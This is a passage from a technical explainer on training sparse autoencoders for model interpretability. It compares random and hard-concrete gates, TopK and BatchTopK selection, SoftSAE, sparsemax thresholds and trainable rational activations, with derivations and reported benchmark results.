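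$$(1-p)\,a^2 + p\,(a-m)^2 = (a-pm)^2 + p(1-p)\,m^2$$

Setting $m = a/p$ removes the first term on the right and leaves $a^2(1-p)/p$.

| $p$ | Magnitude | Penalty | Squared error, soft gate | Expected squared error, random gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | $\lambda$ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $2a$ | $0.5\lambda$ | 0 | $a^2$ |
| 0.1 | $10a$ | $0.1\lambda$ | 0 | $9a^2$ |
| 0.01 | $100a$ | $0.01\lambda$ | 0 | $99a^2$ |

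Switching the feature off costs only $a^2$, so a rarely open gate with a huge magnitude is far worse than no feature at all.

The same reasoning applies to any number of features. Each random draw of the gates gives a hard-gated code, whose squared error plus $\lambda$ times its number of open gates is at least the best L0 loss for that token. The average over draws is also at least that loss, so splitting a feature into many rarely open copies can't bring the average below it.

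Random gates can still collapse early in training. The slope of the expected loss with respect to $p$ is $\lambda - m(2a-m)$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the slope is positive when $m$ is below about 0.106, so training closes the gate of a feature whose magnitude is still too small to be useful. The gradient that would raise the magnitude is proportional to $p$, so it weakens as the gate closes.

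Because an SAE has a linear decoder and a squared error, its expected reconstruction error has an exact formula. If the gates are independent, it is

$$\|x-\bar{x}\|^2 + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,m_i^2\,\|d_i\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the reconstruction with every gate replaced by its probability. An SAE could therefore train with the expected loss of random gates without drawing any random numbers, by using sigmoid gates in the code and adding the variance term to the loss.

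The added term would penalize leakage heavily. In the earlier example, 131,002 inactive features with a magnitude of 0.05 and a gate value of 0.0067 added a squared error of about 0.015. If the gate values are instead the probabilities that the gates open, the same features add about 2.2, more than twice the average squared length of the activation. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

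### The hard-concrete gate

Deeper networks have no such formula, so training has to draw the gates at random. A gate drawn as 0 or 1 passes no gradient back to its probability. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, by Louizos, Welling and Kingma, considers several existing remedies. REINFORCE estimates the gradient from the loss values of random draws, and the estimate is very noisy. A straight-through estimator is biased. The concrete distribution, a smooth version of a random 0-or-1 gate, has a usable gradient, but its gates never reach exactly zero.

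Their hard-concrete gate adds a stretch and a clip to the concrete distribution. Each gate has a trainable logit, $\log\alpha$, and a temperature $\beta$. Training draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = 1.2\,s - 0.1, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

The term $\ln u - \ln(1-u)$ is logistic noise, which is symmetric around zero. The sigmoid turns the noisy logit into a number between 0 and 1. The second step stretches that range to $(-0.1, 1.1)$, and the third clips the result to $[0, 1]$. For example, with $\log\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, drawing $u = 0.3$ gives $\bar{s} = -0.02$ and a gate of exactly 0. Drawing $u = 0.6$ gives a gate of 0.44, and $u = 0.9$ gives exactly 1.

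The gate is nonzero when $\bar{s}$ is positive, which means that $s$ exceeds 1/12. Inverting the sigmoid turns this into a condition on the noise:

$$\ln u - \ln(1-u) > -\log\alpha - \beta\ln 11$$

Logistic noise exceeds $-c$ with probability $\sigma(c)$, so

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma(\log\alpha + \beta\ln 11) \approx \sigma(\log\alpha + 2.4\beta)$$

The penalty is the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected L0. It can be computed exactly and differentiated without sampling. The reconstruction error still depends on the random draws, but its gradient can pass through the formula for $z$ whenever the gate is strictly between 0 and 1.

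After training, the method removes the noise and uses the gate $\min(1, \max(0, 1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha) - 0.1))$. The table compares this gate with the random gate at $\beta = 0.5$.

| $\log\alpha$ | Probability of a nonzero gate | Probability of a gate of 1 | Gate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.057 | 0.005 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.31 | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.957 |
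| 4 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 1 |

Gate values between 0 and 1 do not lower the penalty, because it counts a gate of 0.01 as fully on. A draw has a loss of at least $\lambda$ if its gate is nonzero and $a^2$ if its gate is zero, so the expected loss still cannot fall below the L0 optimum. However, the best magnitude changes from $a$ to $a\,E[z]/E[z^2]$. This is at least $a$ because $z^2$ never exceeds $z$, so the magnitude is slightly too large until the gate is almost always 1.

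### Random gates that depend on the input

In the original method, each gate has the same logit for all inputs and removes a weight or a neuron permanently. An SAE chooses its features separately for each token, so its encoder would have to compute the logit, for instance as $\log\alpha = (\pi-\theta)/T$. The expected L0 at $\beta = 0.5$ is then a sum of sigmoid gates with thresholds about $1.2T$ below $\theta$.

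The penalty therefore keeps the sigmoid's long tail, along with the pressure on rare features from tokens where they are off. If all 131,002 inactive features are five temperatures below their thresholds, the expected L0 includes about 2,860 of them. The corresponding total of 877 for a soft gate was a miscount, but here about 2,860 unwanted features do switch on at random for each token during training, even though their noise-free gates are exactly zero. To bring that number below 1, the features would have to be about 13 temperatures below their thresholds.

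Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, apply input-dependent hard-concrete gates to a related problem in concept bottleneck models, which classify an image using scores for concepts that people can name. A learned matrix turns the image's embedding into one logit per concept, and the resulting gates determine which concepts the classifier can use. Panousis and Marcos compare these gates with sigmoid gates under an L1 penalty and with random 0-or-1 gates.

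After training the gates, Panousis and Marcos freeze the matrix that produces them, apply a cutoff and retrain the classifier. This is similar to refitting an SAE's decoder after switching to hard gates. They found that methods with similar accuracy could behave very differently, and that methods with high accuracy were often worse at selecting the correct concepts. An exact gate controls how many concepts a model uses, but it does not ensure that they are correct.

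*DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz et al., 2026) uses hard-concrete gates to compress mixture-of-experts language models, whose layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The first training stage penalizes the difference between the expected number of nonzero gates and a target. Meeting the target on average does not guarantee that the right number of gates will be exactly 1 and the rest exactly 0. A second stage therefore keeps only the experts with the highest probabilities and trains the choice with a straight-through estimator. The hard-concrete gates did not remove the need for a final hard selection stage, even though each gate was the same for every input.

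### Keeping the largest activations

A TopK SAE computes ReLU activations, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. It needs only a reconstruction loss, so it has no sparsity penalty that could shrink activations or be lowered by rescaling or splitting features. The selected features get their ordinary gradient.

*AbsTopK* (2025) derives both TopK and JumpReLU from L0 by treating the encoder as one step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm. The step starts from a score $v_i$ for each feature and looks for the code that minimizes

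$$\tfrac12\|f-v\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_0$$

Keeping a positive score unchanged adds $\lambda$ to the objective, and setting it to zero adds $v_i^2/2$, so the solution is a JumpReLU that keeps every score above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. Replacing the penalty with a limit of $k$ nonzero entries gives TopK.

TopK's selection still depends on scale. A feature with a shorter decoder column needs a larger activation to make the same contribution, so it ranks higher.

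The fixed budget also works poorly when inputs vary in complexity. Suppose $k$ is 50, and one token contains 20 concepts while another contains 80. The budget matches the average, but the SAE has 30 features too many for the first token and 30 too few for the second.

Features outside the top $k$ get no gradient from the reconstruction error, which is why TopK SAEs usually need an auxiliary loss against dead features. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, give the usual form:

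$$L_{aux} = \|(x-\hat{x}) - \hat{e}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction that uses only the $k_{aux}$ largest activations among features that have rarely or never fired. The loss trains these features to reconstruct the error left by the main reconstruction. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Stępień and colleagues set $k_{aux}$ to 1,152, half the number of activation dimensions, and gave the loss a weight of 1/32. TopK removes the sparsity coefficient but often adds settings for reviving features.

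Some researchers combine selection with a penalty. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds sparsity regularizers to TopK SAEs for vision models and applies them before the selection, so they can also act on activations that the selection then discards.

Selection works for weights too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train small language models, the sparsest of which have only about one nonzero weight in 1,000. After each optimizer step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduce the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training and keep at least four per neuron, which lowers the risk of dead neurons.

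The method keeps the gradients of the zeroed weights, so a weight that drops out can grow and return. An unselected SAE feature gets no such gradient from the reconstruction. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues use exact 0-or-1 masks to find the part of a model that performs a given task. They replace the step's derivative with that of a sigmoid, which is the logistic straight-through estimator discussed earlier. Success with weights is only indirect evidence for SAEs, because a weight is either present or absent for all inputs, while an SAE selects features separately for each input.

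### Sharing the budget across a batch

BatchTopK relaxes the limit on individual tokens. It keeps the $nk$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the two tokens in the example could have 20 and 80 active features.

In use, a token's code shouldn't depend on the other tokens in the batch, so training keeps a moving average of the cutoff to use later as a fixed threshold. The finished SAE is in effect a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all features. Its L0 can differ from the target. Stępień and colleagues measured a mean L0 of 152.8 for a BatchTopK SAE with a target of 140, trained on embeddings from CLIP, a model that links images and text. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with a target of 320 had a mean L0 of 302.3.

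BatchTopK's flexible budget helped slightly on Gemma 2 2B. With a target of 160 features per token, BatchTopK and TopK both explained 90.4% of the variance, but BatchTopK used 150.6 features per token and TopK used 160. However, a token with many high activations does not necessarily contain many concepts. Stępień and colleagues point out that some of those activations may be redundant or noise.

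### Predicting the budget for each input

Designs from 2026 set the number of active features in other ways. SoftSAE uses a small network to predict this number for each input. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes a new threshold for each input from the scores of all features. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) replaces the activation function with a trainable curve. Of these designs, only SoftSAE treats inactive features differently in training and in use.

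| Design | Exact zeros in training | Exact zeros in use |
|---|---|---|
| TopK and BatchTopK | Yes | Yes |
| SoftSAE | Only from the ReLU, until a final hard phase | Yes |
| Dynamic-attention SAE | Yes | Yes |
| Rational SAE | Yes | Yes |

SoftSAE's extra network outputs a number $\hat{k}$ between 0 and twice the target. A smooth version of TopK then gives each feature a weight strictly between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to $\hat{k}$. Each ReLU activation is multiplied by its weight. A penalty keeps the average $\hat{k}$ near the target. Because $\hat{k}$ needn't be a whole number and the weights change smoothly, $\hat{k}$ can be trained by gradient descent.

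The design reintroduces leakage because every feature with a positive pre-activation reaches the decoder. Stępień and colleagues found that as the weights became nearly binary, the model could encode information in features with extremely small weights, bypassing the sparsity constraint. This is direct evidence that an SAE can exploit soft selection, though they do not report how much information leaked.

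To prevent this, they freeze the network that predicts $\hat{k}$ and switch to an exact TopK late in training, which gives the encoder and decoder time to adapt to losing the small weights. This phase lasts 6,000 of 40,000 steps for CLIP and 10,000 of about 146,000 for Gemma 2 2B.

The table shows results for SAEs with 16,384 features on Gemma 2 2B and a target of 320. Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role, so the general feature fails to activate where it should. The last column measures how selectively one can remove a concept by changing a few features, and higher is better.

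| Design | Mean L0 | Variance unexplained | Absorption | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 320.0 | 7.3% | 0.048 | 0.174 |
| BatchTopK | 302.3 | 7.2% | 0.072 | 0.062 |
| Matryoshka | 297.3 | 8.6% | 0.110 | 0.178 |
| SoftSAE | 302.4 | 8.0% | 0.029 | 0.250 |

At almost identical L0, SoftSAE left about 11% more variance unexplained than BatchTopK, so predicting the budget did not improve reconstruction. SoftSAE's features scored better on the other two tests, but this advantage depends on the sparsity level. At a target L0 of 80, SoftSAE had the lowest removal score of the four designs, 0.017, and far more absorption than Matryoshka, 0.093 compared with 0.015.

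SoftSAE also needs more computation. Training on Gemma took about 6 hours, compared with 2.5 for the other designs, and Stępień and colleagues warn that the smooth selection becomes a bottleneck with around 65,000 features. The network that predicts $\hat{k}$ has a hidden layer as wide as the SAE, which increases the number of parameters by at least half. The other designs in the comparison did not have extra features to make up for these added parameters.

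### A threshold computed from the scores

The dynamic-attention SAE gets exact zeros from sparsemax, a function that turns a list of scores into nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It subtracts a common threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$f_i = \max(v_i - \tau,\, 0), \qquad \sum_i f_i = 1$$

Sorting the scores is enough to find the threshold $\tau$. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Raising the first score to 3 moves the threshold to 2 and leaves only the first feature on. For scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 and all four features stay on. An input therefore gets few features when one score dominates and more when many scores are similar.

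The gradient needs no artificial derivative. If $r$ features are on, increasing one of their scores by a small amount $\delta$ raises that feature's weight by $(1-1/r)\delta$ and lowers the weight of each other feature that is on by $\delta/r$. A feature below the threshold gets no gradient through its own score.

However, no term in the loss encourages sparsity. Dividing the scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 by ten switches on all three features, so the number of active features depends on the scale of the scores learned in training. The weights must also add up to 1, so a stronger input cannot raise all its activations together.

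Wang and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 small against TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with $k = 32$. With 12,288 features, its squared error on web text was 0.004 of the activations' size, compared with 0.010 for TopK and 0.060 for BatchTopK. The text results do not include L0 for the new design, so the lower error might come from activating more features. At the next width, 24,576 features, the errors rose to 0.039 for the new design and 0.055 for TopK. Extra features should not make reconstruction this much worse, so some runs may have trained poorly.

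The comparison on images is closer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the dynamic-attention SAE used 24 features per input on average, so Wang and colleagues retrained the other SAEs with $k = 24$. They then classified photographs of food with CLIP, using only the ten features most often active for each class. Accuracy was 59.2% with the dynamic-attention SAE, 49.5% with BatchTopK and 42.9% with TopK.

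The new design has a different threshold from ordinary SAEs, and it also derives the encoder and decoder directions from the same learned vectors. A separate test on ImageNet suggests that sparsemax accounts for most of the gain. With ten features per class, an ordinary ReLU SAE reached 22.2%. Adding only sparsemax raised this to 39.7%, changing only the architecture raised it to 24.1%, and making both changes raised it to 42.1%.

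### Training the activation function

The Rational SAE keeps a penalty but learns the shape of its activation function during training. All features share one curve, a ratio of two polynomials with a denominator that cannot reach zero. A final clamp sets negative values to exactly zero, and the function is the same in training and in use. The curve can be steep enough to approximate a threshold, but it is still continuous and has an ordinary gradient wherever the output is positive.

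Yin and colleagues start from a trained SAE, fit the curve to its activation function and then fine-tune all parameters. A ReLU is easy to reproduce because the curve can start as a straight line and the clamp sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU is harder because its features have different thresholds. Dividing each encoder row by its feature's threshold and multiplying the decoder column by the same threshold puts every jump at the same place, so one curve can fit them all.

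The fine-tuning penalty pushes L0 towards the original SAE's value. Yin and colleagues repeat the run up to three more times to calibrate the penalty, which makes their comparisons easier to interpret than most. A control run uses the same fine-tuning but keeps the curve fixed. The table shows squared errors, multiplied by 100, for SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M.

| Original SAE | L0 | Original error | Fine-tuned, curve fixed | Fine-tuned, curve trained |
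|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For the ReLU SAE, the trainable curve accounts for 93% of the improvement. The curve starts as a straight line and develops a steep rise near zero, similar to JumpReLU's built-in jump. At L0s of about 40 and 80, this closes around 80% of the gap in error between the ReLU and TopK SAEs. SAEs that already have a hard cutoff gain much less, about 2% for JumpReLU and 5% for TopK in this comparison.

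The advantage for TopK grows when more features are active. In SAEs of the same width, the reduction in error rises from 0.6% at an L0 of about 20 to 13.3% at about 640. The absolute gain is small even at an L0 of about 640, because the original TopK SAE already recovers 99.9% of the language model's loss.

Yin and colleagues checked feature quality with sparse probing on eight tasks. Classifiers using all the SAE's features scored 93.71%, compared with 93.69% for the original ReLU SAE. Yin and colleagues did not study interpretability further.
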